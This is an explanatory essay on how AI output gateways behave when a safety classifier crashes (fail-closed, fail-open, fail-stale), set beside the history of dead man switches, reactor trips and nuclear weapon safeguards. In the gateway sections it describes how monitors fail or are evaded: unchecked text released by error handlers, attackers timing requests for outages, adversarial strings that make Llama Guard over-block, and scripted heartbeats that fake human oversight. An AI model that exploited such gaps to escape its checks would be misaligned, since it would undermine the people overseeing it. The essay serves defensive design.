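# Dead man switches and fail-closed gateways for AI model output

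## What happens when the check on a model's output crashes

Many companies that use large language models route the model's text through a gateway, which is software between the model and the person or system that receives its output. A gateway can include one or more checks, each of which returns a verdict on a piece of output or an action the model proposes. The control layer decides whether output may pass. It consists of the checks, the policy rules behind them, the monitors that watch the traffic, and the people who supervise the whole system.

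A gateway is fail-closed if nothing passes when a check cannot complete. A dead man switch similarly acts when an expected signal stops. For example, the handle in a train cab applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

Gateways already carry heavy traffic. LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter each offer one interface to models from many providers, and *FailureAtlas* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in this kind of software, reports that LiteLLM's users include organisations that make millions of calls a day. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's in-house gateway served more than 12,000 developers in September 2026 and handled about 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. That is about 140 million tokens a minute, so even a brief failure of one check can affect a lot of text.

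### One reply and one crash

Suppose a bank's customer asks the bank's chat assistant about a disputed card payment. The gateway receives the question, may check it, and passes it to the model, which writes its answer one token at a time. An output classifier, a second model placed between the first model and the customer's screen, reads the answer and returns "allow" or "block". *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a classifier, which Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. Uber holds each reply until the classifier returns its verdict as a single token.

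The simplest arrangement is to hold the whole reply until the classifier has checked it, but the customer then sees an empty screen while the model generates the text. Streaming avoids this wait by sending text as the model generates it. In NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, a test of the company's guardrail software, streaming cut the average time to the first token by 85 percent. With streaming, the classifier has to check the text in blocks. NVIDIA's default block is 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous block for context.

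Suppose the answer is 600 tokens long and the classifier checks it in three blocks of 200. The classifier approves the first block, but runs out of memory and crashes halfway through the second, so it never returns a verdict on that block.

If the check crashes under a fail-closed design, the gateway sends no more of the model's output. A customer who has already received 200 tokens then sees an error message, or a sentence that breaks off in the middle.

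Under a fail-open design, output passes unchecked when a check cannot complete. The rest of the response appears at the usual speed, and the customer notices nothing. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this behaviour in the Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes with a success code, and only an error object in the response data marks the text as unfiltered.

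A fail-stale design keeps using the last version known to work when it cannot read new rules or data. This helps only with some crashes. If the classifier failed while loading a new rule file, the gateway can return to yesterday's file and check the remaining blocks against it. If the classifier's server has run out of memory, nothing is left to apply yesterday's rules, and the gateway cannot infer the verdict on the second block from the verdict on the first. A fail-stale gateway therefore still needs a fail-closed or fail-open rule to fall back on.

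It also matters whether text is checked before or after it is sent. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's Bedrock service by default holds each piece of a reply until the scan finishes. Documentation hosted by Mintlify describes the opposite default for NVIDIA's software, which sends each block immediately and checks it afterwards. With NVIDIA's default, if the classifier crashes while checking the second block, the customer already has that block, and a fail-closed gateway can only withhold the third.

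| Design | Tokens the customer receives | Tokens without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed; gateway holds the whole reply for its verdict | 0 | 0 |
| Fail-closed; gateway holds each block for its verdict | 200 | 0 |
| Fail-closed; gateway sends each block, then checks it | 400 | 200 |
| Fail-open | 600 | 400 |
| Fail-stale; the previous rules still load and run | 600 | 0, though 400 passed under older rules |

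Safety engineers call the two bad results a dangerous failure and a spurious stop. In a dangerous failure, the protection can't act when it is needed, as when the fail-open gateway's last 400 tokens contain another customer's account details. In a spurious stop, a fault in the protection halts the system when nothing else is wrong, as when the fail-closed gateway cuts off a good answer. Designers choose between them by picking a safe state, the condition in which the system does the least harm, and putting the system into it when something fails. For the bank's assistant, an empty screen is a reasonable candidate. Half an answer is less obviously safe, because the missing half may have contained a warning or an exception. The engineering blog post *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (tianpan.co) therefore recommends a clear retraction message over a frozen half-paragraph.

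### A check inside the gateway and a check it calls

Whether the customer's reply stops can depend on where the classifier's code runs. If the classifier is a library inside the gateway's process (a running program with its own memory), a crash that ends the process also ends the gateway. The gateway can then no longer copy tokens from the model to the customer, so the connection drops and the reply stops, even if the team intended the system to fail open.

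There are two ways to lose this protection. One is to run the check in a sandbox, which keeps the host program running when the check crashes. The host then needs a rule for whether to release or block the output. The other is to let an application hold its own key to the model provider. The application can then bypass a gateway that is down, perhaps through a fallback that someone added to improve uptime. PayPal prevents this for applications on its common interface by having the gateway obtain the provider's credential, so the applications never hold a key.

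A called check works differently. It runs as a separate service, often on another machine, and the gateway sends it text over the network and waits for a verdict. When the service crashes, the gateway keeps running. It still has the second block in memory and is still able to forward it. What it does next depends on its error-handling code, which might look like this:

```
try:
    verdict = classifier.check(block)
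except Exception:
    log("classifier failed")
    verdict = "allow"
```

The same gateway is fail-closed with "block" in the last line. A post on tianpan.co argues that most teams choose between failing open and failing closed by accident, when a programmer writes a handler that logs the error and carries on, or one that turns every error into a refusal. The post also claims that almost no team knows which mode it runs, but has no survey to support this. Still, the mechanism it describes is real, and a few lines of code can produce it.

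A crash that raises an error is easier to handle than a hang. A hung service accepts the connection and never replies, so the gateway can only distinguish it from a slow one by setting a time limit. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter of the same name that screens developers' prompts to coding assistants. The filter blocks the prompt if no answer comes within 10 seconds, if the answer is not valid JSON (a standard data format), if the network or the login fails, or if the classifier returns a decision the program does not recognise. The stated reason is that a missed detection exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. This argument is strong for a leaked password but weaker for a support chat, where one crashed classifier can inconvenience every customer at once.

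PayPal's gateway uses both arrangements. It runs on Envoy, an open-source proxy, which calls a separate control service for decisions about identity, permission and spending, while a filter inside the proxy's own process translates the text and counts tokens. Sasidharan and colleagues asked what happens to a request when each component breaks. The gateway blocks the request if the control service is unavailable or a data-protection check cannot complete (fail-closed). Traffic continues if the service that collects metrics is down (fail-open), and the last good set of policies stays in force if a new set fails to load (fail-stale). Because one gateway can fail in all three ways, the terms describe single checks better than whole gateways.

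A failure in PayPal's data-protection check is easier to handle than a failure in an output check. The data-protection check inspects the prompt before the model has written anything, so a failure there leaves nobody with half a reply. By default, streamed replies at PayPal don't wait for any outside service, because a single reply can arrive in thousands of pieces and the engineers did not want a network round trip for each. A check on the meaning of a reply can rarely avoid a network call. Uber's classifier, for example, runs on dedicated accelerators and, at about 30 billion parameters, is far too large to load into a proxy. When a call to such a check fails, the error handler determines whether the reply is released or blocked.

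### No verdict and a wrong verdict

Dead man switches and fail-closed gateways address the case where a classifier crashes and returns no verdict. No failure setting helps when a working classifier returns the wrong verdict, because the gateway receives a well-formed "allow" and acts on it. Pal and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,000 user requests and agent replies. In its best configuration, it passed 47 of the 996 messages it should have blocked, or 4.7 percent, and blocked 36 of the 1,004 legitimate ones. The remedy for these errors is better training, testing and policy writing.

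On traffic like Uber's test set, a fail-open gateway passes 4.7 percent of disallowed text when its classifier is running and all of it when the classifier is down. One minute of outage therefore lets through as much disallowed text as 21 minutes of normal operation. If the classifier is down for one hour in a 30-day month, the outage adds only about 3 percent to the month's total. On these figures, a team that wants to reduce the total would do better to improve the classifier than to change how the gateway fails. This calculation assumes that disallowed text arrives at a steady rate, but someone who can cause the crash, or who notices it, can save the worst requests for the outage.

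The two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. A check can return no verdict without crashing. For example, 2.1 percent of the prompts sent to Uber's classifier exceed its limit of 4,096 tokens, and the serving system rejects them before the classifier runs. A fault can also produce verdicts that look normal. *FailureAtlas* includes, among its recurring gateway faults, code that processes a stream in pieces and loses what it held from the previous piece. A classifier behind such code would keep approving fragments, and the gateway would register no error. tianpan.co also cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, wrongly block more than 97 percent of the requests that contained them. To users this would look like an outage, although the classifier was answering every time.

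A second check does not always help when the first stops responding, because one fault can disable several supposedly independent protections. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Uber, for example, uses the same model to check requests and replies. This simplifies maintenance, but a corrupted update to that model could disable both checks.

### Dead man switches, kill switches and watchdog timers

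A fail-closed gateway blocks a piece of text when the classifier returns no verdict on it. But the classifier can keep working after the people and systems that oversee it have stopped. If the on-call engineer falls ill and the monitoring service stops on Friday, the classifier will still approve replies on Sunday, and a gateway that checks only for a verdict will let them through. Machines have long had devices that respond to this kind of absence. The devices' names are easy to confuse because all of them can stop the machine, but they differ in what triggers the stop.

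A kill switch stops a system only when someone or something triggers it. The red emergency button on a factory machine is a kill switch, because a person has to notice the danger and press it. At the bank, the equivalent is an engineer who sees bad replies and turns the assistant off, so the assistant stays on if the engineer is asleep.

A dead man switch is triggered when a signal stops. On walk-behind lawn mowers sold in the United States since 1982, the blades must stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle. The bank could require its supervisors to confirm every hour that they are watching, and have the gateway stop all output when a confirmation is late. Programs usually use a heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the sender is working. Everyday names for these devices can be misleading. The "kill cord" that ties a boat's driver to the engine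 cut-out is a dead man switch, because it works when the driver falls overboard and can do nothing.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that forces a reset or a stop unless something restarts it in time. Usually the monitored program restarts the countdown itself, so the countdown runs out if the program freezes. Often the aim is to get the program running again. A watchdog might restart the bank's classifier within seconds, but the gateway would still need a rule for the second block in the meantime. A countdown can also serve as the clock inside a dead man switch. A lease uses the same idea, since it is a permission that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it.

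The word "closed" has opposite meanings in plumbing and electricity. A closed valve stops the flow, but a closed electrical switch completes the circuit and lets current through. Gateway terminology follows the valve, so a fail-closed gateway stops output, whereas an electrician who hears that a relay "fails closed" will expect the power to stay on. Many emergency-stop buttons keep their contacts closed while the machine runs, so a broken wire opens the circuit and stops the machine. An electrician would call this failing open, although in gateway terms the button has failed closed.

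The builders of an AI system have to decide whether it should stop when the control layer sends no signal and, if so, how to make sure that it does. Tram and railway companies faced the same questions in the early twentieth century, when electric traction made it practical for one person to drive alone.

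## Dead man controls on trains and machines

### The air brake

Railways had automatic air brakes, which stop a train when a signal is lost, before they had dead man switches in drivers' cabs. The signal is the pressure of compressed air in a pipe that runs the length of the train, and this pressure holds the brakes off. When it drops, a valve on each car lets compressed air from the car's own tank into the brake cylinder, and the brakes come on. The driver slows the train by letting air out of the pipe. A burst hose also lets air out, so it stops the train too. If the brakes instead needed pressure in the pipe to come on, a burst hose would leave the train unable to brake.

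A collision in Melbourne on 5 June 2001 shows how a train's air brakes respond to a broken brake pipe. An empty six-car train ran into the back of a passenger train at Footscray station, just after the passenger train's driver had released his brakes to leave. The impact pushed the passenger train forward and snapped couplings between its rear cars. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Collision between suburban electric passenger train 6369 and the empty express electric* (2001), this broke the brake pipe, and the loss of air applied the emergency brakes in every car.

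The air brake responds to broken equipment, but if the driver collapses while the equipment is intact, the brake pipe stays full and the train keeps going. Stopping the train then requires a signal that depends on the driver.

### The spring-loaded handle

A dead man's handle uses a spring to detect when the driver lets go. The driver pushes the handle down against the spring and turns it to set the power. While the handle is down, a rod beneath it presses on a switch inside the controller, and the motors can draw current. If the driver lets go, the spring lifts the handle and the rod moves off the switch, which cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes. (In some switches that fire weapons, the spring instead completes a circuit on release.) A broken wire also stops the train, causing a spurious stop. A broken spring is worse because the handle can stay down after the driver lets go.

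Some early controllers had a large button on top of the handle, which the driver held down with the palm. Others had a lever that the driver turned through 90 degrees and held there. Many later trains had a pedal, which left both hands free.

The dead man's handle spread with one-person driving. A steam locomotive carried a fireman as well as a driver, and the fireman could almost always stop the train if the driver fell ill. An electric tram had no fire to tend, so it needed no fireman. Dead man controls first came into widespread use with the Birney One-Man Safety Car, a mass-produced American tram that saved wages by needing only one operator. The handle replaced only part of what a second person did, since a fireman might also notice that a healthy driver was going too fast.

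The New York subway was fitting dead man controls to its newer equipment in the early twentieth century. A Manhattan borough historian has counted at least three occasions when the switch worked as intended there, in 1927, 1940 and 2010. The count may be incomplete, but it suggests that almost none of the drivers who held the handle down all day ever had the emergency it was designed for.

The Malbone Street wreck did more than any other accident to promote dead man controls in New York, although they would probably not have prevented it. On 1 November 1918, during a strike, the Brooklyn Rapid Transit Company put a crew dispatcher named Antonio Luciano in charge of a train with about 650 passengers. He had received less than three hours of classroom instruction, while the norm was at least 90 hours of instruction and practice. His train entered a curve beneath Malbone Street at 30 to 40 miles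 an hour, where the limit was 6, and derailed, killing more than 90 people. Luciano was conscious throughout and walked away from the wreck. He later testified that the train had not responded to him, but the company examined the brakes and found them in good order, with no sign that he had used the emergency brake. At the trial, no one properly explained why the train was going so fast.

Driver incapacity did not cause the Malbone Street wreck, but the wreck still strengthened the case for fitting dead man controls to every train. Over the following years, the operators also added trackside train stops, which apply the brakes when a train passes a signal at danger, whatever the driver is doing. Train stops therefore come closer to addressing the cause of the wreck.

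### The Waterfall crash

A dead man control failed to stop a train south of Sydney on 31 January 2003. The four-car Tangara left Waterfall station at 7:12 am, carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. About a minute and a half later, it overturned on a curve and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died. The official investigation, the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated soon after leaving the station, with the power lever set to maximum.

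The train had two data recorders, but the operator, the State Rail Authority, had never switched them on, so investigators estimated its speed from the times at which it crossed each section of track. They put it at about 117 km/h entering the curve, where the limit was 60 km/h and the train would have overturned at about 110 km/h. A pathologist found that the driver had severely blocked arteries, which he would have given as the cause of death if there had been no crash injuries. The investigators acknowledged that fatigue was another possible explanation, since the driver had just returned from five weeks' leave to early-morning shifts. In either case, nobody was controlling the train while it ran at full power, and the brakes never came on.

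A Tangara driver could show that he was present by twisting and holding the grip on the power lever or by keeping a foot on a pedal. Either was enough, so letting go of the grip had no effect while the pedal stayed down. The driver had to hold the pedal in the middle of its three positions, because too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. The driver who collapsed weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators thought the weight of his legs probably kept the pedal in the middle position, which gave the same signal as an alert driver would.

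The investigators tested this explanation in a driving simulator with three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight, who pretended to be unconscious. With both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs alone kept the brakes off. One foot could be enough if the legs were crossed. The brakes also stayed off when the feet were wedged under a heater above the pedal or the knees were wedged under the desk. An incapacitated driver could sometimes keep the twist grip in position too, but the investigators could not repeat this reliably. They then reproduced some of the pedal results on a moving train.

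The problem may have extended well beyond heavy drivers. The ATSB's report on the Footscray collision, published 14 months before the Waterfall crash, described a 1992 study of the same type of pedal. The study found that a load of about 6.5 to 11 kg held the pedal in place. It estimated that an average man's leg put 7.2 kg on the pedal and that a leg at the 95th percentile for weight put 9.5 kg on it. Both loads are within that range, so by these estimates at least 45 percent of men had legs of the right weight to hold the pedal in place if they lost consciousness.

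After the crash, the NSW Ministry of Transport measured the pedal from the wrecked train and five others. Setting the pedals took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 8.5 to 9.7 kg, but once set they stayed down until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5 kg. An alert driver presses hard enough to set the pedal at the start of a journey, and afterwards the weight of an average leg is more than enough to hold it down. These figures only suggest what would happen with lighter drivers, because the share of a leg's weight that reaches the pedal depends on the seat and the driver's posture, and the simulator volunteers were all large men.

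State Rail had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring", and that jamming his feet under the heater had the same effect. The manufacturer replied in December 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem, but accepted in March 1991 that the problem was possible in theory for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters, risk assessments and proposals for improvement followed for another 12 years, yet the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the device safer. The only change they found was that the grip twisted in a different direction, for occupational health reasons. After the crash the manufacturer's solicitors argued that all pedals of this kind have limitations, and that State Rail's specification had not required a pedal without them.

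Routine testing could not have revealed the fault. Drivers checked the pedal's basic operation every day, and every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal with a foot until a light came on. This test shows that the pedal responds to a foot, but not that it will release under the foot of someone who has collapsed. The maintenance manuals set no standard for the forces involved. The dangerous failure was in the design, and the components from the wrecked train worked correctly when investigators tested them.

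State Rail's other protection against a collapsed driver was the guard at the back of the train, who had a valve that could apply the emergency brakes but did not use it. His training had not covered how to recognise a speeding train, and trains often exceeded the limit on that stretch. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge drivers. The guard on this train realised that something was wrong only when it failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late.

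### Upper limits, fresh responses and automatic braking

The Tangara pedal's upper limit on pressure was meant to detect a driver who had slumped forward. Industrial robots use a similar limit with more success. A technician who works beside a moving robot holds a three-position enabling switch. The robot can move only while the switch is half pressed, so letting go or squeezing hard stops it. Stopping on a hard squeeze matters because a frightened person may clench the switch instead of releasing it. On standard designs, easing the grip after a hard squeeze does not restore power, and the technician has to release the switch fully and start again.

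Holding a half-squeeze takes some muscular control, which an unconscious driver is unlikely to maintain, whereas a leg can rest on a pedal without any. An upper limit on pedal pressure helps only if an incapacitated driver's pressure falls outside the accepted range, and on the Tangara it often fell inside. Touch sensors can also mistake an unconscious driver for an alert one. The speed controller on Nottingham's trams detects the driver's hand electrically, so a bag or a stick should not activate it, but an unconscious driver's hand still may.

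Vigilance devices address the problem by requiring the driver to do something new at intervals. After a waiting period, the device usually shows a warning light, then sounds an audible warning, and finally applies the brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. On some trains the driver responds by releasing the pedal and pressing it again, which a slumped driver cannot do. Newer devices also restart the waiting period whenever the driver uses the controls, so a busy driver gets fewer warnings. They also shorten the waiting period at higher speeds.

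State Rail already had vigilance devices on its locomotives and several other types of train, but not on the Tangaras. At Waterfall, the train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. The inquiry commissioned a study, which concluded that the vigilance device used on State Rail's double-deck intercity trains would have braked the train enough in that time to prevent the accident. The NSW Ministry of Transport warned against relying on this result elsewhere, because a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest vigilance cycle.

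However, shorter intervals mean more interruptions. In the Footscray collision, the driver of the empty train could not remember the last stretch before the impact and had probably kept his foot on the pedal without being aware of it. The ATSB recommended a review of dead man pedals after the collision, but cautioned that vigilance devices might work less well on a busy city network, where trains run close together and drivers already have a lot to do.

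A 2019 collision between two Australian freight trains showed another limit. One locomotive had a vigilance device that lit a warning after 40 seconds without input from the driver, sounded an alarm 10 seconds later, and then applied the emergency brakes if the driver still did not respond. ATSB (2024) found that the device worked as designed. The driver, who was badly short of sleep, kept answering it, although his responses slowed over the 35 minutes before he passed a stop signal. He had passed 33 green signals in a row over two hours, as Global Railway Review's *ATSB* reports, and was almost certainly unaware of the caution and stop signals that followed. He applied the emergency brakes only when he saw the train ahead.

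Waterfall and the freight collision both show that the sign of life must be something only a working operator can produce. The weight of a leg fails this test because a dead operator's leg still has weight. Pressing a button when a buzzer sounds shows that the operator is conscious, but not that they are paying attention to the signals. A software heartbeat has the same weakness if it comes from a timer that keeps running after the monitored program has frozen. Partially automated cars have this problem too. Tesla's Autopilot has checked for a driver by sensing the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel, and after a crash US investigators asked for better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged, according to ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation*.

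Another approach is to monitor the train instead of the driver. The Waterfall inquiry recommended automatic train protection, which slows or stops a train that exceeds its permitted speed or travels further than it is authorised to, as ITSR's *Waterfall Report 36* (2016) explains. Because it doesn't rely on a signal from the driver, it can work when the driver is dead, drowsy or, like Luciano, untrained. Installing it takes much more work than installing a pedal. In March 2020, 17 years after the crash, only two of the 177 recommendations were still open, and this was one of them, according to *Report No 40 Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Incident*.

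### How users defeat the switch

Some Tangara drivers defeated the pedal. Each cab carried red flags on wooden sticks, and drivers told the Waterfall investigators that some colleagues wedged a flagstick between the desk and the pedal to hold the pedal in the middle position. The investigators examined a random sample of 29 cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight, someone had put a gum-like substance under the desk, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. They also heard of drivers who used elastic bands or bags to hold the twist grip. They found no evidence that the driver who died had done any of this.

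Drivers had complained that the device was hard to use and had reported injuries similar to repetitive strain injury. The investigation did not establish that discomfort was the reason for the flagsticks, but it is an obvious motive, because drivers feel the strain on every shift but may never need the protection in their career. The three-position pedal may have made the discomfort worse, since holding a foot within a narrow range of pressure is harder than pressing down.

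Some boat users do something similar with the kill cord, tying it to the boat instead of to themselves because unclipping it whenever they move about is inconvenient. The engine then keeps running if the driver falls overboard, and the boat can circle back and hit people in the water. Such accidents have killed people and caused others to lose limbs.

The American lawn mower rule, which requires the blade to stop within three seconds, shows how a regulator can take convenience into account. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wrote the rule to reduce cuts and amputations, according to its *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers, 16 C.F.R. Part 1205*. The limit is short because a user can walk from the handle to the blade in a few seconds. LSU AgCenter's *Lawnmower Safety Standards* describes a second control, often a thumb lever, that the user must operate before the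 main bar will engage. This makes it harder to start the blade by accident.

The rule also requires that, on a mower the user starts by hand, releasing the bar must stop the blade without stopping the engine, with some exceptions, according to the text in PocketLaw's *Walk-behind rotary power mower controls*. Stopping the blade makes the mower adequately safe because the blade is what injures people. Leaving the engine running means the user does not have to pull the starter cord again after moving a branch or emptying the grass bag, which removes one reason for tying the bar down. The exceptions weaken this benefit. LSU AgCenter notes that cheaper mowers stop the engine as well, while more expensive ones use a clutch to disconnect the blade.

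Users are likely to bypass a switch that annoys them, and making the switch better at detecting whether they are alert can make it more annoying. A pedal with a narrower range would catch more slumped drivers but tire the alert ones, and a more frequent buzzer would catch a collapse sooner but interrupt more journeys. The bank whose supervisors must confirm every hour that they are watching its chat assistant would face the same conflict. If they confirm by pressing a single button, a supervisor who finds this tiresome can write a short script to press it all weekend. If they must summarize recent replies instead, a script is less likely to pass, but a busy supervisor has more reason to write one.

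## Automatic shutdown in reactors, nuclear weapons and process plants

People can fake the regular sign that some dead man switches require, as when a driver wedges down a pedal or a supervisor writes a script to press a button. Many industrial protections instead rely on a physical supply, such as electric current or compressed air, and act when it fails. This works well where stopping is safe, but stopping some machines is dangerous.

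### Reactor trips

A reactor trip, also called a scram, is a fast shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons, and each split releases more neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Control rods contain materials such as boron or cadmium that absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods into the core stops the reaction within seconds.

Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, at the University of Chicago and ran it on 2 December 1942. A rope tied to a balcony rail held one safety rod out of the pile, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood beside the rope with an axe. If he cut it, heavy weights would pull the rod in. The weights needed no power, but this was a kill switch because someone had to notice trouble and swing the axe. Another safety rod went in automatically when instruments measured too many neutrons. It caused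 a spurious stop that morning, before the chain reaction could sustain itself, because the team had set the limit too low. The experiment succeeded that afternoon.

In many later reactors, an electromagnet replaced Hilberry's rope. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic latches hold the control rods above the core. Sensors measure neutrons, temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and each keeps a relay energised while its reading stays within limits. If enough relays drop out, breakers open, the latches lose current and the rods fall into the core in about two seconds. A failed power supply has the same effect. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip". An "energise to trip" system instead needs a working supply at the moment of danger, so a cut cable can remove the protection without anyone noticing.

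In a boiling water reactor, the type at Fukushima, the control rods enter from below, so gravity cannot insert them. Pressurised water from a set of tanks drives them up. The valves that hold this water back need both electricity and compressed air to stay shut, so losing either one sends the rods in. The shutdown depends on the pressure stored in the tanks, so the plant has to monitor it.

Since 1971, Criterion 23 of the US General Design Criteria (eCFR) has required reactor protection systems to "fail into a safe state". The design must account for disconnection, loss of electric power or instrument air, and hostile conditions such as fire, steam, water and radiation. The criterion does not always require a stop, because it also accepts a state that the designer has shown to be acceptable "on some other defined basis".

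This flexibility matters because a protection system also has to start equipment. Criterion 20 requires it to operate the control rods and, in an accident, to start other safety systems. Unlike a control rod, which can fall without power, an electric pump needs power to run. Criterion 17 therefore requires two independent circuits from the grid, as well as on-site supplies that still work after any single failure.

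### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fragments of split uranium are radioactive. Their decay releases about 6 percent of the reactor's full power just after shutdown and about 1 percent a few hours later. At Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, 1 percent was roughly 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If nothing replaces or cools the water, the fuel eventually melts. Criterion 34 of the US rules requires a system that can remove this heat even if the plant loses either its outside electricity supply or its own. It does not cover the loss of both, but a later US rule does.

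When an earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, all the operating reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant shut down automatically, according to its owner, TEPCO. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government investigation's interim report, describes the next hours at Unit 1. The earthquake had cut the outside power, so the protection system lost its current and the valves on the main steam pipes closed automatically. This kept radioactive steam inside, but it also cut the reactor off from its normal cooling. Diesel generators started almost at once. Pressure rose in the sealed reactor, and at 14:52 the unit's two isolation condensers started automatically.

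An isolation condenser cools a reactor without pumps. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes that run through a tank of water, condenses there and flows back down. The American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A* explains that the steam line normally stays open, so opening the return line starts the flow, and that the tank holds water for about eight hours. Each of Unit 1's condensers had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and two outside. At 15:03 the operators stopped both condensers because they expected the reactor to cool faster than the permitted 55°C an hour. They then ran condenser A in short bursts by opening and closing its outer return valve.

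The condenser pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so the designers wanted the valves to close if a pipe broke. Sensors compared the pressure on the inside and outside of a bend in the pipe. A large difference indicated that steam was rushing towards a break. A detection circuit carried a direct current while the difference was normal. If the difference grew too large, the current stopped, a relay released, and a second circuit started the motors that closed the valves. A dead battery also stopped the current, so it also caused the valves to close.

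The tsunami then flooded the plant's electrical rooms. Unit 1 lost its last AC power at about 15:37 and its DC power at around the same time. The investigators concluded that the loss of current in the detection circuit had probably started the valves closing. The command to close needed no power, but the motors that carried it out did, and a valve took 20 to 30 seconds to close. The outer valves ran on DC and the inner valves on AC, and these supplies probably failed at slightly different times because the equipment was spread over two floors of two buildings. One outer valve that the operators had left open was later found fully closed, while the four inner valves appeared to have stopped part-way.

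The water left in the tanks gives some idea of how far the inner valves closed. In October 2011, condenser A's tank was 65 percent full; its normal level was 80 percent. TEPCO concluded from the missing water that the valves had not shut fully, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government's investigators pointed out that the loss was also too small for the condenser to have cooled the reactor effectively after the tsunami. The Science Council of Japan (2017) likewise estimated that the loss of power had closed the valves almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on.

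The operators could not see any of this, because their indicator lamps had gone out. None of them had ever seen the condenser in use, and nobody in the control room or the emergency centre thought of the automatic closure. A water gauge started working again at 16:42 and showed the level falling. By 17:15, engineers had calculated that the top of the fuel would be uncovered within an hour, but they did not connect this with the condenser.

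At 18:18 some lamps came back on and showed that two outer valves were closed, including one the operators had left open. The operators suspected that the automatic closure had shut them and opened both, but saw only a little steam. Seven minutes later they shut the return valve again, fearing that the tank was running dry. The emergency centre did not realise this and still believed that the condenser was cooling the reactor, so it worried more about Unit 2. The operators reopened the valve at 21:30, with little effect, and the Unit 1 building exploded the following afternoon.

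It is hard to say how much the automatic closure changed the outcome. The operators had probably closed the return valve between bursts just before the power failed, so the condenser would not have been running even if every valve had stayed in position. But they would then have had only one valve to open, and it was outside the containment. With the inner valves nearly shut, they could not restore the flow, because those valves had lost power and nobody could reach them by hand. The circuit closed the valves whether a pipe had broken or the power had failed, although closing them was unsafe when the condenser was the main source of cooling left.

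### Weapons that lock and weapons that fire

Nuclear weapons should never explode without authorisation, but a state that relies on them for deterrence also wants them to work after an enemy attack. Designers addressed the first requirement by making weapons fail-closed. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks called permissive action links. The lock keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code, so the weapon stays locked if everyone who knows the code dies. Later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts.

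Modern nuclear weapons are also protected against fires and crashes. A barrier surrounds the electronics that arm and fire the weapon, and a switch called a strong link keeps these electronics disconnected from the detonators until the arming system closes the switch. Designers pair the strong link with a weak link, a part that is essential for firing and fails early in a fire or crash. An accident should therefore disable the weapon before damaging the strong link.

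These protections can also stop a weapon from working when its owner wants to use it. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the military bypassed its own lock, much as some Sydney train drivers used flagsticks to hold down their dead man pedals.

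In a fail-deadly design, the loss of a signal triggers an attack. It is meant to deter enemies, who gain less from killing the commanders if retaliation will follow anyway. The US Strategic Air Command put a dead man switch of this kind, known as SWESS, into bombers including the B-52. Once armed, it would detonate the aircraft's nuclear weapons if the aircraft fell below a set altitude, even if enemy missiles had disabled the crew.

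The Soviet Union built a larger system, Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which reportedly entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described how it worked. A senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether the communication links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If the links had failed, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. If that person ordered a launch, a special rocket would transmit the commands to the remaining missiles as it flew over them.

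On this account, a lost communication link matters only if Perimeter has been switched on and its sensors have detected an explosion. Requiring all three conditions makes it less likely that a broken cable will start a war. Even when they are met, an officer decides whether to launch.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted each other about this last step and about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic system at all. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch all missiles automatically once someone had activated it. Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff strategist, said the same year that the military had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence adviser, said the system had been operational by the early 1980s but was not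 completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a missile research institute, said the automatic design was rejected on the advice of Korobushin himself. In more recent accounts, including those of the researcher Pavel Podvig and the journalist David Hoffman, people are still involved in the final decision. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational. There is fairly good evidence that some version of the system exists, but only weak evidence for a fully automatic launch.

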